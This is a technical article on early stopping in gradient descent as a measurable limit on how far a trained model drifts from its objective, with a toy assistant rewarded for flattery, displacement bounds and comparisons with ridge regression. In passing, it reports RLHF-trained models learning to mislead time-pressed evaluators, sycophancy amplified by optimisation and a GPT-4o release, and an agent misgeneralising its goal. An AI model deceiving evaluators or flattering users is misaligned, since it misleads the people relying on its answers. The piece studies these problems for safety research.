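# Early stopping as a limit on how far a trained model departs from its objective

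## Gradient descent, early stopping and the kinds of departure

Early stopping means ending a machine-learning model's training before its training loss, the average error on the training examples, reaches its minimum. Engineers use it mostly to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training examples and gets worse on new ones. It shortens training and needs no change to the loss. It also has a side effect that theorists have studied for decades, which is that a model that takes few steps of limited size cannot end up far from where it began. So perhaps the length of training could serve as a limit, stated in advance, on how far a model's behaviour drifts from what its training rewards, or from what its designers meant the training to reward.

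### One step at a time

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a list of numbers w that training adjusts. A loss turns the weights into a single number for how badly the model does. The gradient of the loss, written ∇, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its own entry in that list:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇L̂(w_t)

Here L̂ is the training loss, η is the step size and t is the step number. The training time after T steps is ηT, and this product matters more than either η or T alone. *From inexact optimization to learning via gradient concentration* (Stankewitz, Mücke and Rosasco, 2021) proves error bounds that are equally good for many pairs of η and T with the same product.

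Take an assistant that answers questions and learns from people's ratings of its answers, and shrink it to two weights. One of them, w₁, sets how heavily the answers rest on evidence. The other, w₂, sets how much they flatter the person asking. Both start at 0. Suppose the ratings collected for training give the loss

L̂(w) = ½(w₁ − 1)² + 0.05(w₂ − 2)²

which is lowest at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2. The flattery term has the smaller factor because, in this invented case, only one training question in ten leaves any room for flattery.

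At the start the gradient is (−1, −0.2). A step of size 0.5 moves the weights to (0.5, 0.1), and the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.31. The gradient there is (−0.5, −0.19), so the next step moves the weights to (0.75, 0.195) and the loss falls to 0.19. Each step halves the evidence weight's remaining distance but reduces the flattery weight's by only a twentieth, so after six steps the flattery weight has reached 0.53 out of 2.

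This run is well behaved because its loss is convex and smooth. Convex means that a straight line between two points on the loss's graph never goes below the graph, and any point where the gradient is zero has the lowest possible loss. Smooth means that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most M·d for some fixed number M (here M = 1). Because of smoothness, if η is no larger than 1/M, each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L̂‖², where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls this the gradient descent lemma and concludes that gradients must eventually become small, since a loss with a lower bound cannot keep falling by a fixed amount.

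If the loss is convex, there is also a bound on how quickly it approaches its minimum. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the standard result that the loss after T steps exceeds the minimum by at most b²/(2ηT), where b is the distance from the start to the nearest minimum. In the toy run b² is 5, so the bound after six steps is 0.83, while the actual excess is 0.11. The bound is loose, but anyone who knows b can calculate it before the first step. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so none of this applies to one directly.

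### Why the lowest training loss is the wrong target

The training loss comes from n particular examples, but people usually care about the population loss, which is the expected loss on new examples from the same source. Nobody can compute it exactly, so practitioners estimate it on held-out examples. Excess risk is the trained model's population loss minus the lowest population loss that any model in its class could reach.

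Suppose the raters in the sample happened to like flattery more than raters in general do, and that ratings from everyone would put the best flattery weight at 0.5. Suppose the designers want no flattery at all. And suppose people later bring the assistant a new kind of question, requests for personal advice, where every single question leaves room for flattery. The same run then has four different scores (all losses are measured from their lowest possible value):

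| Steps T | ηT | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Training loss | Excess risk | Intended loss | Intended loss, new questions | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.700 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.88, 0.29 | 0.155 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.94, 0.37 | 0.135 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.071 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.98, 0.53 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.140 | 1.12 |
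| 20 | 10 | 1.00, 1.28 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.823 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.00, 1.99 | 0.000 | 0.111 | 0.198 | 1.976 | 2.23 |

Training loss falls at every step, but excess risk is lowest after six steps, the intended loss after four, and the intended loss on the new questions after three. By step 100, the training loss rounds to zero, while the assistant does far worse on requests for advice than it did before training.

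How well early stopping works depends heavily on the order in which training learns things. This example favors early stopping because the unwanted habit lies in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, so gradient descent learns it late. If we swap the two factors, so that every question leaves room for flattery and only one in ten calls for evidence, the flattery weight is already 1.5 after two steps, while the evidence weight is 0.1. The intended loss has then risen from 0.05 to 1.17, and the only good stopping time is zero.

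### Where the idea comes from

Applied mathematicians encountered the problem first. In an inverse problem, one observes the output of a known process and wants the input that produced it, such as the sharp image behind a blurred one. In 1951 Louis Landweber proposed a method that corrects a guess repeatedly. Each step runs the current guess through the process, compares the result with the measurement, and adjusts the guess by a fraction of the mismatch. This is gradient descent on the squared error. When the measurements are noisy, the guesses approach the true input for a while and then move away from it, which the field calls semi-convergence. Blurring leaves only faint traces of fine detail, so recovering that detail means multiplying the traces, along with their noise, by large numbers. Because the iteration recovers fine detail last, the amplified noise appears mainly in the later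 guesses.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) traces the use of early-stopped Landweber iterations back to Strand's *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (1974). Statisticians later reached the same procedure by a different route and called it L2-boosting. Rosasco's MIT lecture slides, *Implicit Regularization*, put all of this under the label "name game".

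Neural-network researchers came to early stopping through experiments. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* (1989), Morgan and Bourlard trained small networks to sort 64 noisy points into 16 classes, and repeatedly tested them on a second noisy copy of the same points. Their largest network had ten weights for every measurement. After 5,000 passes through the data, it correctly classified 47.2% of the training points and 40.5% of the test points. After 10,000 passes, the training score had risen to 91.1% and the test score had fallen to 28.1%.

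The same two researchers also trained speech recognisers on 100 German sentences, halting training once the score on separate sentences stopped improving. The size of the network then mattered surprisingly little. A network with ten times as many weights as the best one scored 3.1 percentage points lower. Choosing a stopping point by looking at test data can make results seem better than they are, so in another run they kept a third set of data out of the procedure. They found no significant difference. Chauvin's *Dynamic Behavior of Constrained Back-Propagation Networks*, from the same period, also reports how a phoneme classifier's performance on new patterns varied with the number of training cycles.

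This work led to a method people still use, which is to hold back some data, track the error on it during training, and stop when that error stops falling. The method gives a stopping time for the run in progress but no guarantee before the run starts.

### Five ways to depart from an objective

"Departing from the objective" can mean at least five things. The designers of the rated assistant might worry about any of them:

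1. Training loss left above its minimum. The assistant could still do better on the very ratings it trained on.
2. Excess risk on the same signal. Fresh ratings, from the same sort of people on the same sort of questions, are worse than the best available model would get.
3. A gap between the training signal and the intended objective. Raters approve of answers that the designers would call wrong.
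4. Displacement from the starting model. The weights have moved some distance, whatever that did to the answers.
5. Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. Someone asks for a kind of help that no rater ever judged.

Early stopping deliberately leaves more training loss in the hope of limiting some of the other kinds of departure. In the toy run, stopping after six steps leaves 0.108 of training loss that a longer run would have removed, and this is all the method gives up. Early stopping acts most directly on displacement, which is neither good nor bad in itself. The designers' ideal assistant, with weights (1, 0), is also at a distance of 1 from the start, and a model that never moves has an excess risk of 0.513.

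There is good evidence, and not only from 1989, that early stopping can limit excess risk. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate images by learning to remove added noise. Overfitting harms these models, but it starts late in training. In the paper's simplified network, a training time of order 1/σ², where σ is the noise level, keeps the test loss from exploding as σ goes to zero. Experiments with a U-Net, a standard image network, showed a single best stopping time.

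The gap between signal and intention is a separate problem, because a model can have no excess risk on the ratings and still be bad at the job. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a language model on ratings, makes it easy to confuse three rewards that Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The first is whether an answer is correct, the second is whether a person short of time judges it correct, and the third, the only one that training optimises, is the score it gets from an automatic stand-in for that person.

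Wen and colleagues trained a model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. With a reward model built from public comparisons of chatbots, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With a reward model built for the task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. More ratings of the same kind would only have measured the wrong thing more precisely. The human study compared the model only before and after RLHF, so it doesn't show whether a shorter run would have gained some approval while misleading people less.

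The amount of optimisation does seem to matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) holds the reward fixed and proves that more optimisation increases sycophancy (affirming what the user thinks regardless of the facts) when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the effect of a flawed signal in a widely used product. Training for an update to GPT-4o included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had trials with a small number of users, which rely partly on the same kind of ratings, so a stopping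 rule based on held-out ratings would probably have missed the problem too.

Unfamiliar inputs can cause trouble even when the signal is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a flawed signal "goal misspecification" and a wrong lesson from the training data "goal misgeneralisation". In its example of the latter, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The training data couldn't distinguish "get the coin" from "go there", because either goal would have earned a perfect score. For the rated assistant, the requests for personal advice correspond to the moved coin.

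### The argument in five steps

If early stopping limits anything beyond displacement, it presumably does so by way of displacement. Spelled out, the hopeful argument goes like this:

- A. Training time bounds displacement.
- B. Bounded displacement keeps excess risk small.
- C. The same works when the training signal is wrong.
- D. Bounded displacement means a bounded change in behaviour.
- E. The bound carries over to new kinds of input.

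Step A takes little more than arithmetic. Each step has length η‖∇L̂‖, so if the gradient's length never exceeds B, the weights after T steps are at most B·ηT from the start. Rosasco gives this as a one-line intuition. In the toy run B is 1.02, so the bound after six steps is 3.06, while the true displacement is 1.12. After a hundred steps the bound is 51 and the true displacement is 2.23, because the gradients shrink and the bound doesn't account for that. For convex, smooth losses, Paik and colleagues prove that even without stopping, the weights end up no further from the start than twice the distance to the nearest minimum, which gives a bound of 4.47 in the toy run. Displacement is easy to bound, but it is hard to get a bound small enough to imply anything else.

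Step B is a statistical argument. The gradient computed from n examples differs from the gradient of the population loss, and each update adds some of this error to the weights. If the weights stay inside a ball of known radius, a single bound on the gradient error holds throughout the ball, and it shrinks as n grows. Stankewitz and colleagues apply this argument to linear models with convex, smooth losses that never change too steeply. Their result also includes a term that falls with training time, ‖w*‖²/(2ηT), where w* is the best set of weights and training starts from zero. B is therefore wrong if read as "the less movement the better", because training has to run long enough to learn but stop before it accumulates too much error.

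Step C calls for caution. Sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, but a wrong signal pushes training in the same direction at every step, however many examples there are. In the toy case, even an infinite supply of ratings would take the flattery weight to 0.5, when the designers want 0. Stopping early can limit how long the wrong signal acts, but it can't make the error average out. The version of the toy case with the factors swapped shows how much harm two steps can do.

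Step D holds almost by definition in a linear model, where the output for an input x changes by at most ‖x‖ times the displacement. In a network with many layers, the weights multiply one another, so displacements of the same small size can change the outputs very little or a lot. People who train language models therefore often measure the change in outputs directly, using KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another).

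Step E depends on whether D limits the change on every input of a given size or only the average change over the training inputs. Only the first kind of limit also applies to unfamiliar inputs of that size. In the toy run, the same flattery weight does ten times as much damage on requests for advice as on the training questions. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the general point that infinitely many functions can match the training data and still diverge elsewhere, and that which of them a model learns depends on biases from the optimiser, the architecture and much else.

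The argument can be useful even if some of its steps fail. If training time bounds displacement and displacement bounds excess risk, the result is a classical guarantee about learning from samples, which does not address whether the training signal was good. A limit on drift from the starting model requires no claim about excess risk or a wrong signal, only that training time bounds displacement and that displacement bounds the change in behaviour on all inputs. This limit would be valuable if the starting model was already acceptable, but close to worthless otherwise.

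### What would count as a measurable bound

A measurable bound here is one that someone can compute from quantities logged during training and stated assumptions, before looking at the outcome. Morgan and Bourlard's test curves were useful, but they don't qualify because they are the outcome. For plain gradient descent, the displacement bound B·ηT qualifies if the training code caps the length of every gradient at B, which is common practice. The term ‖w*‖²/(2ηT) qualifies only if someone assumes a value for the length of w*, since the training logs don't contain it.

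A stopping rule can pass the logging test without bounding the model's behaviour. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) adds a penalty of λs² to the training loss, where s is the length of the weights' path and λ is a chosen constant. In the limit of very small steps, and for losses strictly convex in the model's outputs, the paper proves that training with the penalty follows exactly the same path as training without it and halts where 2λs = ‖∇L̂‖. Both sides come from the training run, so the rule needs no held-out data. The path length s is also an upper bound on the weights' displacement, usually a tighter one than B·ηT, but it does not by itself limit how much the model's answers change.

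The bound also has to be tighter than the trivial one. The share of wrong answers that a person accepts can never exceed 100%, so a theorem that bounds it at 130% is correct but useless, and multiplying loose constants over many steps easily produces such theorems. AISI asks for a bound that would meet this requirement. It wants to know how rapidly models forget safety constraints during further fine-tuning, and whether anyone can derive an upper limit on that rate analytically. It lists this among the questions on which it knows of no prior work.

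## Why stopping early acts like a penalty on distance moved

The bound B·ηT gives step A a limit on displacement, but the limit is loose and treats every direction of movement alike. For least squares (a linear model trained on squared error), an exact formula gives the model's parameters after any number of gradient descent steps and shows which movements a short run leaves out.

### Least squares, one direction at a time

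The least-squares loss is shaped like a bowl with elliptical contours. In the toy run, the axes of the ellipses lined up with the two weights. In other problems, rotating the weights lines them up. Along each axis the loss has the form (s/2)(w − a)², where the minimum is at w = a and s is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as w moves. Curvature is high in directions where the training inputs vary a lot.

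The gradient along an axis is s(w − a), so one step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. A run that starts at zero has therefore covered this fraction of the way after T steps:

1 − (1 − ηs)^T

Movement along each direction is independent of movement along the others. A short training run completes most of the movement along steep directions but little of it along flat ones. This effect is called spectral filtering, where the spectrum is the list of curvatures.

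Ridge regression holds the weights back openly. It adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss and then finds the exact minimum of the sum. Along one axis the minimum is where s(w − a) + λw = 0, so ridge covers the fraction s/(s + λ) of the way to a. To compare the two methods at similar strengths, set λ = 1/(ηT). With this choice both fractions are close to s·ηT in a very flat direction. For the toy run, where η is 0.5, the evidence weight has curvature 1 and the flattery weight has curvature 0.1:

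| Steps T | λ = 1/(ηT) | Steep (s = 1), gradient descent | Steep, ridge | Flat (s = 0.1), gradient descent | Flat, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.984 | 0.750 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.642 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.833 |

Early on, gradient descent and ridge give nearly the same result along the flat direction. They differ along the steep one, where gradient descent has covered almost the whole distance after six steps and ridge still leaves a quarter of it. The remaining distance shrinks exponentially with training time under gradient descent, but only like 1/(1 + s·ηT) under ridge.

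So early stopping isn't quite ridge, but it is exactly a penalty of a related kind. Ali and colleagues show that, if ηs is below 1 in every direction, the weights after T steps minimise the training loss plus a quadratic penalty whose strength differs from one direction to the next. In the convention used here, where ridge has strength λ everywhere, the strength in a direction of curvature s is

s / ((1 − ηs)^(−T) − 1)

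After six steps of the toy run, this penalty is 0.016 in the steep direction and 0.277 in the flat one. It approaches its upper limit of 1/(ηT), here 0.333, as the curvature goes to zero. The training loss doesn't include the penalty, but the weights end up exactly where minimizing the loss with the penalty added would put them. If training starts from a pretrained model instead of from zero, the same algebra holds with every distance measured from the starting weights.

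*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extends the equivalence to step sizes that change during the run, replacing the factor (1 − ηs)^T with the product of (1 − η_t·s) over all the steps. The paper also reproduces an arbitrary ridge solution by early stopping, but its construction needs a separate step size for each direction. The formula also covers schedules that shrink the steps quickly. If the step size falls like 1/t², the total training time never exceeds about 1.65 times the first step, so the run remains early-stopped however long it continues.

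### Early stopping against ridge on new data

In each direction, a trained linear model's error comes from the part of the true weight it hasn't learned yet and from the noise it has picked up from the training examples. Ali and colleagues compare these errors for ridge with λ = 1/(ηT) and for gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. With x = s·ηT, gradient flow leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the true weight unlearned, which is never more than the 1/(1 + x) that ridge leaves. Gradient flow covers 1 − e^(−x) of the way to the minimum, which is at most 1.2985 times what ridge covers. The noise error is proportional to the square of that fraction, so it is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times the noise error of ridge. Summed over all directions, the early-stopped model's risk is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every stopping time.

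The result assumes that the noise has the same variance for every example and is uncorrelated between examples. It then holds for any inputs and any true weights if "risk" means the expected squared distance from the true weights or the error at the training inputs. For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove the factor of 1.69 only on average over true weights drawn from a distribution that favours no direction. Under the same averaging, they also show that gradient flow at its best stopping time has between 1 and 1.22 times the risk of ridge at its best λ.

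In practice the gap can be much smaller. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio peaked at 1.2164 when the methods were matched by λ = 1/(ηT), and the ratio of the methods' lowest risks was 1.0036. When they were matched by the length of the weight vector instead, the ratio never exceeded 1.005. For average risk in this setting, how far the weights have moved seems to matter far more than whether early stopping or a penalty limited the movement.

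That left open whether early stopping might do badly on new inputs for some particular set of true weights. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) prove that for every problem in a broad class of linear regressions and every λ, there is a stopping time at which gradient descent has at most a constant times the excess risk of ridge. This holds with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The class requires inputs without heavy tails, a truly linear relationship, and a signal that is not too strong relative to the noise. The paper doesn't give a value for the constant, which may be larger than 1.69. The stopping time is 1/(ηλ) steps if the problem is learnable from n examples. If it isn't, the proof uses step zero, because an untrained model is then about as good as any ridge solution.

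The guarantee does not hold in the other direction. Wu and colleagues also describe problems on which ridge, even with the best possible λ, does worse than gradient descent by a factor that grows with n. The curvatures in these problems fall off as a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−a). The true weights lie mostly in the steep directions, and a number r measures how strongly they are concentrated there. When r exceeds 1, the worst-case excess risk of gradient descent shrinks like n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), while that of ridge shrinks no faster than n^(−2a/(1+2a)). If a and r are both 2, a thousand times as many examples reduce the risk by a factor of about 464 for gradient descent and at most about 251 for ridge.

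In the toy run, no value of λ brings ridge's excess risk below 0.013, while gradient descent reaches 0.0002 after six steps. The best weights are 1 for evidence and 0.5 for flattery, so the model has to move all the way to the training minimum along the steep direction but only a quarter of the way along the flat one. Gradient descent does better because it moves in about that proportion. A ridge penalty weak enough to let the evidence weight get close to 1 also lets the flattery weight move most of the way to the training minimum.

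Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They treat the true weights as random, with the same expected size in every direction and no correlation between directions. The best ridge penalty, λ*, is then the noise variance divided by the expected squared length of the true weights, times the ratio of weights to examples. They prove that gradient descent without a penalty does not match ridge at λ* at any stopping time, except in trivial cases such as when all the non-zero curvatures are equal.

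Their formula for the error shows why. To match the optimum, gradient descent would have to reach the fraction s/(s + λ*) of the way in every direction at the same step. If λ* were 0.333 in the toy run, the steep direction should stop at 75% of the way, which takes two steps, and the flat direction at 23%, which takes about five, so no single stopping time works for both.

The two papers are consistent because they consider different true weights and use different standards. If the true weights favour no direction, ridge at λ* has the lowest average risk of any method, so early stopping can at best match it. According to Ali and colleagues, the risk of early stopping is at most 1.22 times that of ridge, which is well within the constant factor that Wu and colleagues allow. The large gains for gradient descent occur when the true weights lie mostly in steep directions, a case that Stark and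 Steinberger's assumption excludes. They note that their results fail if the true weights point along the steepest direction.

Early stopping also works best on a particular kind of problem. Ali and colleagues point out that gradient flow stopped at a given time is the best possible method when the true weights are drawn from a particular random distribution, with larger weights in steeper directions. The penalties of 0.016 and 0.277 in the toy run correspond to a true weight that is typically about four times as large in the steep direction as in the flat one. Anyone who stops early is implicitly assuming that the true weights follow roughly this kind of pattern.

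A designer who doesn't want to make the bet can combine the methods. Stark and Steinberger show that if the training loss includes a ridge penalty of at least λ* and the steps are small enough, the expected error on new data falls at every step, so stopping early makes the model worse. Sonthalia and colleagues independently showed this for changing step sizes.

### From least squares to any convex loss

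Outside least squares the curvature changes from place to place, and the exact formula for the path is gone. What survives is an inequality that Paik and colleagues call the basic inequality. It applies to any convex loss that is smooth with constant M, as long as η is at most 1/M. For any reference point z whatsoever,

L̂(w_T) − L̂(z) ≤ (‖w₀ − z‖² − ‖w_T − z‖²) / (2ηT)

The proof takes three steps. The first is to see how one update changes the squared distance to z. Writing g for ∇L̂(w_t) and ⟨a, b⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries, and expanding the square, gives

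‖w_t − z‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − z‖² = 2η⟨g, w_t − z⟩ − η²‖g‖²

The second step brings in the loss. Because the loss is convex, ⟨g, w_t − z⟩ is at least L̂(w_t) − L̂(z). The right-hand side is therefore at least 2η times

L̂(w_t) − (η/2)‖g‖² − L̂(z)

By the gradient descent lemma, each update lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖g‖², so the first two terms together are no smaller than L̂(w_{t+1}). Since the loss never rises afterwards, they are no smaller than L̂(w_T) either. This leaves

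2η(L̂(w_T) − L̂(z)) ≤ ‖w_t − z‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − z‖²

The third step is to sum this inequality from t = 0 to T − 1. The intermediate distances on the right cancel, leaving only the first and last. Dividing by 2ηT finishes the proof.

If z is the minimum and the last term is dropped, the result is the textbook bound b²/(2ηT) on how far the loss remains above its minimum. Paik and colleagues get more out of the inequality by keeping both distances and leaving z free. A little algebra turns it into a comparison with ridge that holds at every stopping time:

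min over z of [L̂(z) + ‖z − w₀‖²/(4ηT)] ≤ L̂(w_T) + ‖w_T − w₀‖²/(4ηT) ≤ min over z of [L̂(z) + ‖z − w₀‖²/(ηT)]

The middle quantity is the early-stopped model's training loss plus a penalty for the distance it has moved. The left-hand side is the lowest value of this sum that any weights could achieve, and the right-hand side is the lowest value when the penalty is four times as large. After six steps of the toy run, the three numbers are 0.196, 0.212 and 0.374. Gradient descent minimized only the training loss, but the sum it reached was about 8% above the lowest possible value.

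The toy run isn't unusual in lying so close to the lower limit. Paik and colleagues ran gradient descent on linear, logistic and Poisson regression (a model for counts), both with more examples than weights and with fewer. In every case the middle quantity tracked the lower limit more closely than the theory requires. The lowest risk from early stopping was also close to the lowest from ridge, and neither method was better every time.

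A similar total of loss and distance doesn't guarantee similar weights. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compare the weights themselves. Let u be the ridge solution at λ = 1/(ηT), and let training start from zero. Taking z = u in the basic inequality gives

L̂(w_T) ≤ L̂(u) + (λ/2)(‖u‖² − ‖w_T − u‖²)

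Because u minimises the ridge objective, and the penalty makes that objective rise at least quadratically away from its minimum, there is also an inequality in the opposite direction:

L̂(w_T) ≥ L̂(u) + (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖w_T − u‖² − ‖w_T‖²)

Both can hold only if ‖w_T − u‖² is at most half of ‖w_T‖². The angle between the early-stopped weights and the ridge weights is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the early-stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the ridge weights. In the toy run after six steps, the angle is 3 degrees and the ratio of lengths is 1.27.

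Two models separated by an angle of 45 degrees can behave quite differently. Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar (2018) had earlier shown in *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths* that the two sets of weights lie close together point by point, but their result needs a strongly convex loss, which has at least some fixed amount of curvature in every direction. Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini (2026) note in *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* that this condition necessarily fails in high dimensions. A model with more weights than examples always has directions in which the training loss is completely flat. Without strong convexity, early stopping and ridge can even converge to different limits as training time grows and λ shrinks, so Wu and colleagues' bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

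### A displacement bound from the training log

The choice of z that matters most for step A is the starting point itself. With z = w₀ the first distance in the basic inequality is zero, and rearranging gives

‖w_T − w₀‖² ≤ 2ηT × (L̂(w₀) − L̂(w_T))

The squared displacement is at most twice the training time multiplied by the fall in training loss, so a model can't move far in a short time or without reducing its training loss. In the toy run, the loss falls from 0.700 to 0.108 over the first six steps. This bounds the displacement by the square root of 2 × 3 × 0.592, which is 1.88. The true displacement is 1.12, and the older bound B·ηT gives 3.06. After a hundred steps, the new bound is 8.4, the true displacement is 2.23, and B·ηT is 51. The new bound grows more slowly because it depends on the square root of training time.

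The bound does not require convexity. The gradient descent lemma needs only smoothness and η ≤ 1/M. Since each step has length η‖g‖, the lemma implies that a step of length d lowers the loss by at least d²/(2η). The squared step lengths therefore sum to at most 2η times the total fall in loss. The square of a sum of T numbers is at most T times the sum of their squares, so the squared length of the path is at most 2ηT times the total fall in loss. The displacement can't exceed the path length, so the same bound applies to it. The result therefore also holds for a neural network trained by plain full-batch gradient descent, wherever the steps are small enough for the local curvature.

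Suppose a hypothetical network with a million weights is trained for 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01, so that the training time is 10. If the training loss falls from 2.3 to 1.5, the squared displacement is at most 2 × 10 × 0.8 = 16, so the weights have moved a distance of at most 4. A distance of 4 could mean a change of about 0.004 in every weight, or a change of 4 in a single weight and none in the rest. The bound allows both, though they could have very different effects on the model's answers.

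The formula is more useful before a run than after it, when anyone who has saved the initial and final weights can measure the distance directly. Most training losses can't fall below zero, so the fall in loss can't exceed the starting loss, and the displacement can't exceed the square root of 2ηT·L̂(w₀). For the invented network, this limit is 6.8. The only assumption that is hard to check in advance is that every step will be small enough. It is easy to check during the run by comparing the drop in loss at each step with (η/2)‖g‖².

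The bound can fail when the step size η exceeds 1/M. For example, suppose a single weight has loss ½w², so that M is 1, and starts at w = 1. A step of size 1.9 overshoots the minimum and lands at −0.9. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405, so training appears to be working, but the squared displacement is 3.61, ten times the formula's upper bound of 0.361. For step sizes between 1/M and 2/M, a corrected bound replaces the factor of 2 with 1/(1 − Mη/2). This gives exactly 3.61 in the example and grows without limit as η approaches 2/M. Beyond 2/M the loss can rise, in which case the original formula gives a negative upper bound on a squared distance, which is impossible.

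Adam, the optimiser that many language-model developers use in some form, breaks the bound even with small steps. It divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size, so the weight moves by roughly η per step whether the slope is steep or gentle. If the loss falls along one weight with a constant slope of 0.001, then after T steps Adam has moved the weight by about ηT, while the loss has fallen by only 0.001·ηT. The squared displacement is then about (ηT)², which is 500 times the 0.002·(ηT)² that the formula allows. Training time still limits displacement under Adam, because no weight can move much faster than η per step. But the limit is around ηT times the square root of the number of weights, or a thousand times ηT for the invented network, and a small fall in training loss no longer implies a small movement.

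### When there is no minimum to reach

For convex losses that have a minimum, the weights never move farther from their starting point than twice the distance to the nearest minimum, even if training never stops. But the loss for logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, often has no minimum. The model gives a "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This loss has no minimum when the training examples are separable, meaning that some weights classify every one correctly. Such weights always exist when there are at least as many weights as examples and no example's inputs are a linear combination of the others'. Each doubling of those weights lowers the loss, because it makes the model more confident about answers it already gets right.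 Under gradient descent, the weights therefore grow without limit, while their direction settles on the one that leaves the widest margin between the two classes.

Suppose a one-weight model predicts whether a rater will approve of an answer. The true approval rate is 80%, but the training set contains only one rating, an approval. With very small steps from zero, the weight after training time ηT satisfies w + e^w = 1 + ηT. At a training time of 4.4, the weight is 1.39 and the model predicts exactly 80%. At 100, the weight is 4.6, the prediction is 99%, and the expected loss on new ratings is 0.92, which is worse than the 0.69 of an untrained model that predicts 50%. At 10,000, the prediction is 99.99%. The training loss has no minimum at any finite weight, so only stopping keeps the weight finite. The displacement bound still holds because it doesn't require a minimum, and it limits the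 weight to 11.8 at a training time of 100.

Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that logistic regression behaves in much the same way. They assume Gaussian inputs, labels that follow a logistic model, and more weights than examples. For every such problem, there is a stopping time at which the excess risk goes to zero as the number of examples grows and the model becomes calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If training never stops, the population loss goes to infinity and the error in the probabilities stays above a fixed positive level.

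The proof uses the basic inequality again, with z set to the true weights w*. As long as the model's training loss is no lower than that of w*, the left-hand side isn't negative. If training starts from zero, the distance from w_T to w* is then at most ‖w*‖, so the learned weights are at most twice as long as the true ones. This guarantee no longer holds once the model fits the training examples better than w* does. Wu and colleagues therefore stop at the step where the training loss first reaches that of the true weights (or of a simplified version of them, if the true weights are infinitely long). That loss is unknown in practice, and they say the rule isn't a usable algorithm. The result shows that a good stopping time exists, but not how to find it from the training log.

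Ridge would also keep the weights finite, but here it doesn't always closely match early stopping. If the examples nearest the boundary between the classes span all the others, each stopping time can be matched with a ridge penalty λ so that the distance between the early-stopped weights and the ridge weights goes to zero as training continues, even though both sets of weights grow without limit. If those examples don't span the others, the distance can go to infinity. Wu and colleagues construct a case with only two training examples in which it does so, though extremely slowly, no matter how λ is matched to training time.

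Shrinking the weights after training can reduce a model's overconfidence, but it doesn't change which side of the boundary an input falls on, so the model gives just as many wrong yes-or-no answers. Wu and colleagues show that training without early stopping can also increase the number of wrong answers, in problems with a few informative directions, many uninformative ones and noisy labels. In these problems, any model that classifies all n training examples correctly has an excess error rate of at least order 1/√(ln n). Halving that bound requires raising n to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. An early-stopped model needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error. The informative directions can't account for the noisy labels, so a model that fits every label has to use the uninformative directions.

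## Training as gradient descent with errors from sampling

Wu and colleagues' stopping time for logistic regression depends on the true weights, so nobody can compute it. Stankewitz and colleagues prove a guarantee with a stopping time that, for some common losses, can be computed from numbers available before training starts. They treat training on a sample as a slightly faulty version of training on the whole population. Their theorem directly tests step B, the claim that bounded displacement keeps excess risk small.

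### The gradient error

Ideally, training would follow the gradient of the population loss L, but it has to use the gradient of L̂ instead. If e_t is the difference between the two at step t, the usual update becomes

w_{t+1} = w_t − η(∇L(w_t) + e_t), where e_t = ∇L̂(w_t) − ∇L(w_t)

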